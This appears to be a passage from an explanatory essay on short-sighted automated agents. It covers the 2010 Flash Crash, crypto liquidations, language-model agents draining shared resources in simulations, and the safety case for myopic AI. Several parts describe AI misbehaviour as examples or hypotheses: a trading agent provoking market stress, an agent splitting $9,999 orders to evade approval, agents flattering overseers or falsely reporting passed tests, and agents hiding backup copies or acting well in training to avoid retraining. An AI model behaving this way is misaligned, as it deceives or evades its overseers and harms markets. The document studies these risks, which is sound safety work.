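Many people doubted that one sale could have caused the crash, because $4 billion is small compared with the US stock market. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimate that under the usual assumption, in which selling 1% of all shares lowers the price by 1%, the sale would have moved prices by only 0.03%. They propose a different formula, with constants taken from about 400,000 earlier orders in US stocks:

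fall = 1 − exp[−0.0005 × (V / $40 million)^(1/3) × (σ / 2%)^(4/3) × X / (1% of V)]

X is the size of the sale, V is the average daily volume in dollars, and σ is how much prices typically move in a day. For the first ratio, V is in 2005 dollars. With X = $4.37 billion, V = $293 billion and σ = 1.07%, the formula gives a fall of 0.61%. That is 20 times the usual estimate, but the actual fall was 5.12%.

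Kyle and Obizhaeva think the speed of the selling may account for the difference. The fund sold everything in about 20 minutes, while two earlier orders of similar size had taken five and six hours. If the temporary effect on the price grows in proportion to speed, selling 15 times as fast would turn 0.61% into about 9%, which is more than enough. They acknowledge that this part of their analysis is speculative. Their theory can at least explain why prices recovered during the selling. It holds that traders first took the rapid sales as a sign of terrible news, then changed their minds when no news came.

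Another dispute is about what kind of orders the fund sent. A sell order can wait in the order book for a buyer, or it can trade immediately and use up buy orders already there. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never sent the second kind, which would make the program an unlikely cause of the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen obtained the fund's trading data and found that half of the orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

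Menkveld and Yueshen do not treat the sale as a sufficient explanation. In *The flash crash* (2019), they present what they call "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage between markets broke down. The E-mini and SPY track the same index, so arbitrageurs normally keep the two prices together, and a seller in one market can in effect reach buyers in the other. Without arbitrage, the fund had to rely on buyers in the E-mini market alone. Arbitrageurs were probably a large part of the group that had absorbed most of the excess selling, so losing them would have been serious.

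Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices on different exchanges drifted apart shortly before the crash, and that the first stocks affected were also the first to crash. At the widest gap, a trader could buy the E-mini for over 1% less than the price at which they could sell SPY. Yueshen estimates that the fund lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading at such prices, or roughly 2% to 6% of the value of the sale, so the rule harmed its owner as well as everyone else. The order of events does not show whether the price gaps caused the crash, because arbitrageurs may have withdrawn in response to the same selling that moved the price.

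In 2015 the US government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders that he did not intend to let trade. He later pleaded guilty to this illegal practice, called spoofing. Aldrich and colleagues reconstructed the E-mini's order book to the millisecond and found many extra sell orders in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the current one. On a range of sample days, such distant orders had almost no effect on later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and find the data consistent with the regulators' explanation that it was caused by a large, badly executed sale when traders were already nervous.

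Extreme price moves that quickly reverse are also older than high-frequency trading. Gao and Mizrach (2016), in *Market quality breakdowns in equities*, searched US stock prices from 1993 to 2013 for sharp falls that reversed within the day. Their average daily frequency was 1.03% over the whole period but only 0.34% from 2010 to 2013. Sharp rises that reversed were just as common. An earlier draft gives a lower long-run average, 0.64%, but also shows a decline. Automated trading has not made such events more common in single stocks, but it may have made them more likely to happen in many stocks at once. Both falls and rises become more likely when stocks start moving together, and Gao and Mizrach find that high-frequency trading helps predict when they will.

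### Short horizons, scarce capital or a bad sell rule

The sell rule probably did more to cause the crash than short-sightedness in general. A program that sold 75,000 contracts evenly over five hours would have sold 250 a minute, less than a tenth of the actual program's pace before the pause. It would have been just as short-sighted, since it would still have ignored the price and the buy orders left after its sales. But high-frequency traders could not have sped it up by trading with each other, and buyers would have had hours to arrive. The designers' specific mistake was to treat trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb.

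With a longer horizon, the fund's program would also have put a value on the remaining buy orders and slowed its selling as they disappeared, because each sale made the next one worse. A simple lower limit on the price would have had a similar effect without any forecast.

It is less clear that a longer horizon would have changed what the intermediaries did, because nobody knew that prices would recover. A trader who had known would have had good reason to buy and wait, since buying at the bottom, at 1,056, and selling at 1,113 made $2,850 per contract. Absorbing the whole 34,000-contract gap would also have meant holding about $1.8 billion of contracts, almost six times the intermediaries' largest combined holding. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theory by the economists Huang and Wang in which such crashes happen even though market makers choose their limits optimally. In this theory, staying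 ready to buy is costly, so market makers prepare for ordinary imbalances and not for rare, very large ones.

A trader who cares only about the next two minutes and a patient trader with little capital would both refuse to hold many contracts, so the account records cannot show which explanation is right. In either case, the limits on holdings can be reasonable for each firm but too low for the market as a whole. HackerNoon's *How Trading Algorithms Can Trigger Flash Crashes* describes a simulation in which each market maker considers its own inventory limit proper, but together the limits cause a crash through the same hot-potato trading.

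Short holding periods contributed to the crash because they inflated the trading volume that the fund's program used to set its selling pace. If the program had sold at a fixed pace, the same rapid trading would have done much less harm.

### Trading pauses and price bands

The CME's pause appears to have worked, since prices began to recover almost as soon as it ended. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of such pauses, because an auction gathers buyers together instead of rewarding whoever trades first. Aldrich and colleagues are not sure that the pause caused the recovery. Reports of SPY trades were increasingly delayed during the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the data feed began to mark these trades as late. This may have helped prices recover, because traders could tell that some of the alarming prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call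 this explanation preliminary, and the pause may still have been necessary.

Regulators introduced trading pauses for single stocks within weeks of the crash. From June 2010, a 10% move within five minutes stopped trading in a large stock for five minutes on every US exchange. This rule acted only after a bad trade had happened. The limit up-limit down system, which exchanges phased in from April 2013, blocks such trades. For most large stocks, nobody can trade more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. With Accenture at about $40, the lowest possible price would have been about $38 instead of one cent. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

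Price bands limit the damage that trading programs can do together, without requiring any firm to change its program or know what other programs are doing. But they don't supply the missing buyers, so an investor who urgently needs to sell may have to wait.

The evidence on pauses is mixed. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that single-stock pauses on Nasdaq tended to break a price trend and helped traders find a new price, but that afterward prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. The low frequency of breakdowns that Gao and Mizrach found for 2010 to 2013 is weak evidence about the effect of price bands, which began only in 2013. The decline in breakdowns also started earlier, after SEC rules from 2005 that tied the exchanges more closely together.

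The bands were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when the Dow fell by more than 1,000 points in early trading. They triggered almost 1,300 pauses in more than 470 stocks and funds. With so many stocks paused, arbitrageurs struggled to value the funds that held them, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Each pause protected investors in one stock or fund, but together the pauses interfered with the arbitrage that keeps prices in line. Writing in CFA Institute's *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* before the bands came in, Madhavan expected the reforms to help but not to rule out another crash with a different trigger.

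### Forced sales in crypto markets, 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges let customers make large bets with little money, and their programs close a bet before the customer's losses exceed the money behind it. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of a coin. A 10% fall would use up the $1,000, so the exchange sells at a loss of, say, 9%. If it waited and the price fell 12%, the trader would owe $200 more than the exchange was holding, and the exchange might have to cover it. Selling promptly is the right choice for the exchange, but the sale also lowers the price. If many sales push the price down by another 10%, the exchange also sells the coins of traders who put up $2,000 for the same position.

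On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices fell sharply. CoinGlass, a data company, counted more than $19 billion of forced closures within 24 hours, the most it had ever recorded. Unlike in 2010, real news started the fall, so the forced sales can have caused only part of it, and nobody has established how much.

The effect of an exchange's own rule is clearer with USDe, a token that is supposed to be worth $1. It fell to about $0.65 on Binance, the largest exchange, while staying close to $1 on some other markets. Binance used its own exchange's price to value the USDe that customers had pledged as collateral, so its program closed bets whose collateral was worth much more elsewhere. The company later paid about $283 million to customers who lost money because of this and similar problems with two other tokens. As in Menkveld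 and Yueshen's account of the 2010 crash, the price fell furthest where sellers were cut off from buyers in other markets.

When forced sales and reserve funds cannot cover the losses, exchanges close other customers' winning bets as a last resort, a procedure called auto-deleveraging. This keeps the exchange solvent but can harm careful customers. A trader might own coins on one exchange and hold an equal bet against them on another, so that a fall in price causes no overall loss. If the second exchange closes the bet, the trader is left with unprotected coins in a falling market and may sell them.

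*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) examines this procedure on Hyperliquid, an exchange that closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes on 10 October. The paper proves that no such rule can fully protect the exchange's solvency, its revenue and fairness to traders at once. Better rules can reduce the harm, but each exchange still chooses its rule mainly to limit its own losses.

### What regulators say about AI trading agents

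The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules that someone could have read in advance, but firms are now beginning to use AI models that learn how to trade. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms relying on similar models or data could build up similar positions and then sell at the same time in a crisis.

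The committee also warns that a planning agent might learn that it makes more money during market stress, and then act to make such stress more likely, even though nobody intended it to. A myopic trading program has no incentive to do this, because the profit comes later. A longer horizon could therefore keep a trading agent from accidentally exhausting the market's buyers, but it could also give the agent an incentive to exhaust them deliberately.

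Regulators still know little about how widely firms use such agents. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked good data. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized British authorities for their wait-and-see approach and urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests designed for AI. The 2010 records show that high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three days before it, which suggests that such tests should let several firms' programs trade with each other.

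## Language-model agents that share a limited resource

In simulations, agents built on language models have often emptied a shared lake by overfishing, even though they can explain why overfishing does this and can talk to each other about how to avoid it. The trading programs in the Flash Crash, by contrast, followed fixed rules and could not discuss the falling price.

### Five agents and one lake

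In GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, used it to test 15 language models. Each month, every agent decides privately how much to catch. The agents then see everyone's catch and discuss it. The fish left in the lake double, up to the limit of 100 tons:

S(t + 1) = min(100, 2 × [S(t) − H(t)])

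Here S(t) is the stock at the start of month t and H(t) is the total catch. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and for factories that pollute a river.

A full lake stays full if the agents take no more than 50 tons a month, or 10 each. The table compares this with a group in which each agent tries to take 12.

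| Month | Stock if each takes 10 | Stock if each tries to take 12 | Catch per agent so far, taking 10 | Catch per agent so far, trying for 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 24 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 32 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 32 |
| 12 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 32 |

In the third month the greedier agents try to take 60 tons in total, but only 40 are left, so each gets 8. They stay ahead of the careful group for three months, but by the end of the year each has taken 88 tons less than a careful agent.

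Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times per model, which makes 15 runs.

| Model | Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight others, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B | none | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

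An average total of 20 units per agent means that the five agents took all 100 units, usually in the first month. These models are long out of date, but the experiments give some evidence about why the groups failed.

### Short-sighted, selfish or bad at predicting

An agent can empty a lake because it gives no weight to next month's catch, gives no weight to the other agents' catches, or misjudges how the fish and the other agents will respond. Adding a continuation value would help a short-sighted agent. A selfish agent needs a limit on its catch or a reward that depends on the whole group, and an agent that predicts badly needs better information or training.

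The catches alone do not show whether agents overfish because they are short-sighted or because they are selfish. A patient agent may still overfish if it is selfish, as in the earlier lake example with ten boats. A ton left in the lake becomes two tons next month, but an agent that shares them equally with four others gets back only 0.4 tons. Leaving the ton benefits a selfish agent only if it leads the others to hold back too, which is possible in GovSim because the agents see every catch.

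Piatti and colleagues think most models failed to sustain the resource because they could not predict how greedy catches would affect the group over time. In separate tests of 150 problems each, models that more often picked a sustainable catch when asked alone also kept the resource going longer in the simulation. Even the best model picked a sustainable catch only 30% of the time. Test scores are strongly linked to how long the resource lasted, but this does not prove that this skill made the difference, because more capable models tend to be better at many tasks.

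Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence. Piatti and colleagues used universalization, the practice in moral philosophy of asking "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average, and each agent collected 29 more units.

An agent that gave no weight to the future would have had no reason to change its catch after reading the sentence, so the result suggests that the agents were not purely short-sighted. But the sentence also included the safe amount, so the agents did not have to calculate it, and some models may have treated it as an instruction. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from moral reasoning.

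Discussion also reduced overuse. Without it, overuse rose by 22% for the four models that had succeeded in more than a tenth of their runs. In most conversations, the agents agreed on limits at or below the safe level, but these agreements were not binding because each agent still chose its next catch privately.

Selfishness can also do damage. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to work out how to share the resource before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%. All five agents used the same model, so the likely causes are the newcomer's goal and its ignorance of the group's history. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

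### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models on a harder version of the lake. Each agent needs seven tons a month to survive and drops out if it falls short and has no savings. In half the runs, the agents could also propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The table covers the version in which the lake's capacity stays at 100 tons, with five runs per entry.

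| Model | Lake lasted 12 months, without laws | Lake lasted and nobody starved, without laws | Lake lasted and nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

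Without laws, the lake lasted in 29 of 40 runs, or 73%, compared with 53% for the best model in 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Rehm used only the lake, which was the easiest of the three versions for the 2024 models. The survival requirement also gives agents a hint, since an agent that takes only the seven tons it needs stays well below the safe limit of ten. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents averaged exactly seven tons.

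The newer models also fail differently. In 2024, even with GPT-4o, 11% of the agents' catches were each larger than what the whole group could safely take that month. In Rehm's experiments, about 1% at most were that large. When the newer groups overfish, several moderate catches add up to too much, as in the example with 12 tons each.

Without laws, Claude Haiku 4.5's agents overfished every month, and the lake lasted less than three months on average. With laws, all its agents survived in four runs out of five. Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished without laws, but on average only 1.6 of the five were still alive at the end, even though the lake could have fed them all. A longer look-ahead window might have helped Haiku's agents, but Mistral's needed to catch more fish and share them better.

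Across all eight models, laws raised the share of runs without starvation from 53% to 75%. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study, so it is only moderate evidence that self-government helps.

Results were much worse when the lake shrank over time. In one version, its capacity fell from 100 to 65 tons, so the agents had to save some of the early surplus for the later months. Only 5% of groups avoided starvation, with or without laws. GPT-5.4 Mini, which had been perfect on the stable lake, failed in every run. The text agents read before drafting laws gives the capacity as 100 tons and mentions no decline, so they may have had to infer from the falling numbers that conditions would get worse. What looks like short-sightedness may therefore be partly a lack of information.

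The votes are clearer evidence that the agents give less weight to delayed harm. Before each vote, Rehm's software tests the proposed law on the current state of the lake and lists the immediate effects. If a law would remove an agent from the group only in a future crisis, the list omits the removal. Rehm took one such law and varied when the removal would happen. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the removal was immediate and the list named the victim, but 55% of the time when the removal came later.

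Two-thirds of the voters' written reasons mentioned the delayed removal, so most voters had noticed it. Hiding the victim's name had a much smaller effect than the delay, since an immediate removal that didn't name the victim won 15% approval. Checking each law once, against today's conditions, has the same weakness as testing one battery on one afternoon.

Better predictions of the other agents do not always make the resource last longer. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran all three versions of GovSim using Qwen3.5-35B, without discussion between agents. The resource lasted about 3 of the 12 months when agents simply reasoned about the situation, and about 2, 4 and 6 months with three methods that ask each agent to predict what the others will do. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first.

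The paper's own method instead has each agent work out from the task whether the group should divide a resource, work on it together or take turns. With this method, the resource lasted about 10 months. Identical agents tend to arrive at the same division without exchanging messages, so groups built from different models may find this harder.

None of these tests includes the most capable models of late 2026. Better reasoning may help. On Rehm's harshest lake, which could not feed all five agents, turning on extended reasoning raised survival without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. But Rehm also cites several studies in which more capable models, or models with stronger reasoning, cooperated less.

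### An energy reserve and impatient agents

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried to separate self-interest from short-sightedness. In their simulation, four agents produce surplus electricity by day and need electricity at night. They can store energy privately, cut their demand, or draw on a shared reserve. Each agent has instructions to protect its own supply. The agents cannot communicate or see how much the others have taken.

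The reserve refills according to a logistic rule, which in its basic form is

refill = r S (1 − S / K)

where S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity and r sets the speed. The refill is largest when the reserve is half full. With K = 100 and r = 0.4, it is 10 units at a level of 50 but only 6.4 at a level of 20. If the agents draw 12 units every round, the reserve shrinks, and once it is below half full it also refills more slowly.

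Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 agents all preserved the reserve when their total demand was no greater than the largest possible refill. When demand exceeded that refill by 20%, all three groups drained the reserve below half full within five to seven rounds. Their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the largest refill, so on average the agents asked for about as much as they needed despite the shortage.

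Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the agents' behavior with two calculated solutions. One maximizes the value of electricity service to the whole group, while in the other each agent maximizes only the value to itself. When each round counts 95% as much as the one before (γ = 0.95), both solutions preserve the reserve, so patient self-interest cannot explain why the agents drained it. Their behavior looked more like the selfish solution with a lower γ, and the researchers call them "impatient optimisers".

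This is the best evidence here for short-sightedness, though poor prediction is still a possible explanation. The calculated solutions use the reserve's exact refill rule, but an agent that misjudges that rule could drain the reserve even if it cared a great deal about later rounds.

A more direct test would change only how the agents consider the future. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a 2025 study along these lines, in which agents sustained a shared resource better when they explicitly considered future consequences than when they chose myopically. However, considering consequences may help by correcting bad predictions as well as by extending a short horizon.

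### The beer game

Supply chains are a useful comparison because their members can share a goal and still cause trouble. In the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next company up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. Players pay for unsold stock and for orders they cannot fill on time. Their shared goal is to minimize the chain's total cost.

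Suppose a wholesaler sells 8 crates a week, has 12 in stock and wants 20. It receives 8 crates a week from earlier orders. Each week it orders enough to replace its sales and close the gap, but forgets the crates already on the way.

| Week | Crates received | Stock after sales | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 28 | 0 |

Customers bought 8 crates every week, but the wholesaler ordered 16, 16, 8 and 0 from the distributor because it didn't count the crates already on the way. Those crates are part of the state carried over from one week to the next. If the distributor makes the same mistake, its orders to the factory will swing even more. Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect.

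In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the four players with copies of a language model. Customer demand started at 4 units a week and then rose to 8. They ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each setup. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Variation between runs |
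|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after special training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without any special help, GPT-5 mini agents had average costs 33% lower than those of teams of Georgia Tech students, and Qwen-3 4B agents had average costs 77% lower. But a bad run of the same game could cost more than twice the average. Orders varied little at the retailer but much more at stages farther up the chain, and the variation grew over the weeks. This happened even when customers bought exactly 4 units every week, so the agents must have created the swings.

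Long and colleagues attribute the unstable orders mainly to consistent mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and ignoring goods already on the way, rather than to random variation in the models' answers. The orders remained unstable even when the model answered each question 10 or 100 times and the most common answer was used. Since the players share a goal, poor modeling of the chain is a more likely explanation than selfishness. Telling all four agents what customers were buying that week cut costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick. However, the more advanced models did worse with five weeks of demand history and an analysis than with the current figure alone.

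A spending limit also helped, though it didn't make the agents better at planning. It cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The reported saving for Qwen-3 4B is 3% in one part of the paper and 22% in another. In the test with the larger saving, the limit also roughly halved the variation between runs. The limit has to be loose enough to allow for a real surge in demand but tight enough to stop a panic order, and it is hard to set when demand is uncertain.

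Training produced the largest improvement. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games and reinforced decisions that led to lower costs than the same decisions in other games. They trained one model on all four positions. When they instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

Long and colleagues take this to mean that agents need feedback about the whole system. However, the reward behind their best results was each agent's own cost from that week to the end of the game, so the successful agents did not need a reward for helping the others. The clear difference was that they shared one model and pooled their experience. That may have made the four players more predictable to each other, though the comparison does not test this directly.

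### Are safe agents safe together?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers many ways interacting AI agents can cause harm, including miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 report for Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues argue that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", even when one organization controls all the agents.

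Reid and colleagues describe six ways for such a group to fail:

- One agent's error spreads to others that build on it.
- Agents misunderstand each other's messages.
- Agents built on the same model share the same blind spots.
- Agents agree with each other too readily.
- Agents misjudge what the others know or will do.
- Agents pursue goals that conflict.

The last two are easy to confuse. In one of the report's examples, a shop's forecasting agent predicts a surge in demand for old game consoles. The purchasing agent orders a huge number just as the pricing agent raises the price by 250%, and the consoles don't sell. Telling each agent about the other's plan could prevent this. In another example, one agent must keep products in stock and another must limit the cash tied up in inventory. The second agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases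 of $9,999. These agents already understand each other well enough, and more information would probably make the conflict worse, so the company would have to change the agents' goals.

Both examples are invented. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) also relies partly on an imagined case, in which competing booking agents leave restaurants fully reserved but half empty. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) builds scenarios to identify risks and describes research on the subject as just beginning. Scenarios can show how a failure might happen, but not how often it would.

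Experiments support the narrower claim that groups of agents can drain a shared resource or amplify each other's mistakes even when no agent intends harm. The 2024 GovSim results are weak evidence that safe agents become unsafe together, because the models also chose badly when asked alone. The energy reserve is a closer match, since each agent followed its instructions and the damage came from their combined actions. A cleaner experiment would select agents that each manage a lake well alone, then put five of them on the same lake.

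### From simulations to deployed systems

Many companies could end up with agents that share a limited resource. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention computing capacity, emergency reserves, and services that restrict how many requests they accept. An agent that fills a shared computing queue with its own jobs is much like one that takes 12 tons of fish.

The simulations differ from such systems in several ways. Most use copies of a single model, which is realistic inside one company but less so in a market where rivals choose different models. The lake follows a simple rule, and nobody loses money when it is empty. A real operator could step in or cap each agent's use from the start. But real systems can have far more agents and less predictable resources, which might make them harder to manage.

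Small design choices can also change the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five when its agents could pass laws, so a score on one version of the lake is weak evidence of how the same model would behave under other rules. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure to real consequences. A company could begin by giving several agents a small shared computing budget, since an operator can easily refill it if the agents use it up too soon.

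## The argument that a short-sighted agent is safer

Impatience probably helped drain the shared reserves in the simulations. Some AI safety researchers want agents to be impatient anyway, because the most dangerous things an AI agent could do seem to require patience.

According to this argument, an agent that cares only about its current task has little reason to deceive its developers, gather power or resist correction, because the benefits come later. Suppose a coding agent has a goal that its developers would not like. To avoid retraining, it would have to do the work they want for months and pursue its own goal only once they stop watching. Collecting passwords to gain power would take time away from today's task, and hiding a backup copy of itself to resist correction would not help with that task.

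The safety argument is that deception, power-gathering and resistance all give up something now for a later gain, so an agent that gives the later gain no weight has no reason to do them. *Open Problems with Myopia* applies this reasoning to an agent whose only aim is to imitate a human. A patient imitator might hand the human an overly simple plan, because someone who follows a simple plan is easier to imitate afterward. A myopic imitator would have no reason to do this, because it gives no weight to making its later work easier.

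Short-sightedness doesn't always remove the incentive to deceive, because some deception is rewarded immediately. An agent that earns approval for each answer can gain by flattering the overseer or falsely reporting that a test passed. In the essay's extreme case, the agent has an incentive to alter the overseer's brain chemistry.

Myopia also does nothing to prevent mistakes. A myopic agent that imitates people might see someone buy paperclips, conclude that people generally acquire paperclips, and turn everything it can reach into paperclips.

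### A button that costs 10 points later

The essay tests the argument with a small game. In each episode, the agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing earns 1 point in the current episode but loses 10 points in the next. Leaving the button alone stands for deception, because the agent gives up reward now to have more later. The designers therefore want an agent that presses.

If γ is the weight that the agent gives to the next episode, then

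value of pressing = 1 − 10γ

A myopic agent has a γ of 0, so pressing the button is worth 1 point and it presses. At a γ of 0.9, pressing is worth −8 points and the agent doesn't press. The choice changes at a γ of 0.1, so even a small weight on the next episode is enough to stop the agent from pressing.

An agent that always presses earns 1 point in the first episode and −9 in every later one, while an agent that never presses earns 0 throughout. Because always pressing leads to a much lower total, it is a good sign that the agent ignores the next episode.

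### Why a myopic agent might leave the button alone

The agent in one episode is almost identical to the agent in the episode before, so it might reason that its predecessor faced the same choice, thought the same way and did the same thing. If it presses the button, it should then expect −9 points in this episode, 1 point from its own press minus the 10 it loses because its predecessor pressed. If it doesn't press, it should expect 0. An agent that reasons this way leaves the button alone, even though it doesn't care about its successor, because not pressing is evidence that its predecessor didn't press either. This kind of reasoning is called superrationality.

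The agent can have reason not to press even if its choice and its predecessor's are not certain to match. Let q be the amount by which the agent's own press raises its estimate of the probability that its predecessor pressed. Pressing is then worth 1 − 10q, so the agent will not press if q is above 0.1.

Whether an agent reasons this way depends on its decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. The predecessor's choice is already in the past, so an agent that follows this theory presses. The essay suggests building agents with a deliberately limited version of this theory, but warns that a causal agent could see that it would earn more under a different theory and change itself.

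One comment on the essay argues that common forms of reinforcement learning already discourage superrational choices, because they reinforce each action according to the reward it earns. Training can favor these choices instead if developers train many agents side by side and keep those with the highest total reward over many episodes, because agents that leave the button alone earn higher totals. Krueger and colleagues found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that adding this kind of outer selection sometimes produced agents that were not myopic.

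The result can also fail if the agent doesn't know which step it is at. Suppose a press takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. If p is the probability that the agent is past step 1,000, and so would lose those points itself, pressing is worth 1 − 10p. With 2,000 equally likely steps, p is 0.5 and pressing is worth −4. With 1,050 steps, p is just under 0.05 and pressing is worth about 0.5, so the agent presses. A real agent may be unsure whether it is still in training or already in use, and the essay argues that this doubt could make deception worthwhile even for a myopic agent.

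A stranger version of the game has two buttons. STOP ends the game and gives the current agent 1 point. DEFERENCE takes 1 point from the current agent and gives 10 to the agent before it. STOP seems better for an agent that already exists. But the earlier agent might simulate its successor before deciding whether to let it exist, so an agent that suspects it is that simulation may press DEFERENCE to improve its chances of existing.

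Finally, an agent can myopically pursue the wrong goal. If its goal at every step is to leave the button alone, it will do so without considering the future. Any sequence of actions is the myopic choice for some goal, such as one that gives each of those actions 1 point and everything else 0, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. A more worrying example is an agent whose goal at each step is to do well in training, because it would look well-behaved throughout training. The essay describes this as unlikely in practice because such a goal is more complicated than most of the goals that developers train for.

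### Myopic training and myopic cognition

In myopic training, developers reward or approve each action without considering its later consequences. A trained system has myopic cognition if it does not itself weigh those consequences. The safety argument depends on myopic cognition, but developers directly control only the training.

Suppose a robot gets a reward each evening for the cans it collected that day. It might end up with the goal of collecting as many cans as possible today, or as many as possible ever. If both goals lead to the same behavior on training days, the reward cannot favor either. The second may be easier to learn, since it needs no end date.

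A system can also acquire long-range plans by imitation. A language model that only predicts the next word of a business founder's memo still has to infer what the founder is planning.

In a worse case, the robot has learned to care only about red cans. If it is short-sighted, it ignores the other cans and scores badly. If it cares about red cans over the long run and understands how training works, it may collect every can for now so that training does not change its goal. The far-sighted robot scores better, so a training process that scores the robot only on each day's cans could favor it.

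### Ngo and Shah on immediate approval

Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, two AI safety researchers, debated in 2020 whether myopic training is worth its drawbacks. Ngo argued that it makes agents much harder to train without a clear benefit for safety.

An agent that learns only from immediate feedback will be useless at long tasks unless that feedback already reflects what comes later. The overseer therefore has to give an approval score, M(s, a), for taking action a in state s. For the battery that could sell 1 MWh for $60 in the afternoon or $200 in the evening, a good overseer would score selling in the afternoon at 60 and holding at 200. The program would only have to pick the action with the higher score.

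Ngo points out that any such set of scores matches some ordinary long-term reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

The last term is the best score available in the next state. With γ at 1, selling in the afternoon gets a reward of 60 − 0 = 60, and holding gets 200 − 200 = 0. These are the dollars that each choice earns that afternoon. A program trained on immediate approval therefore has the same best behavior as one trained on dollars, and forecasting the evening price is equally useful to both. So Ngo sees no reason to expect training on immediate approval to produce a program that does not plan ahead.

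Myopic training makes the overseer's job harder because they have to judge each action immediately. In ordinary training, an overseer who can't tell whether an agent's email was a good idea can wait for the reply before deciding on the reward. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo could learn from a simple rule that determined who won. Ngo estimates that requiring an overseer to understand the merits of each move in advance would have delayed the program by years or decades.

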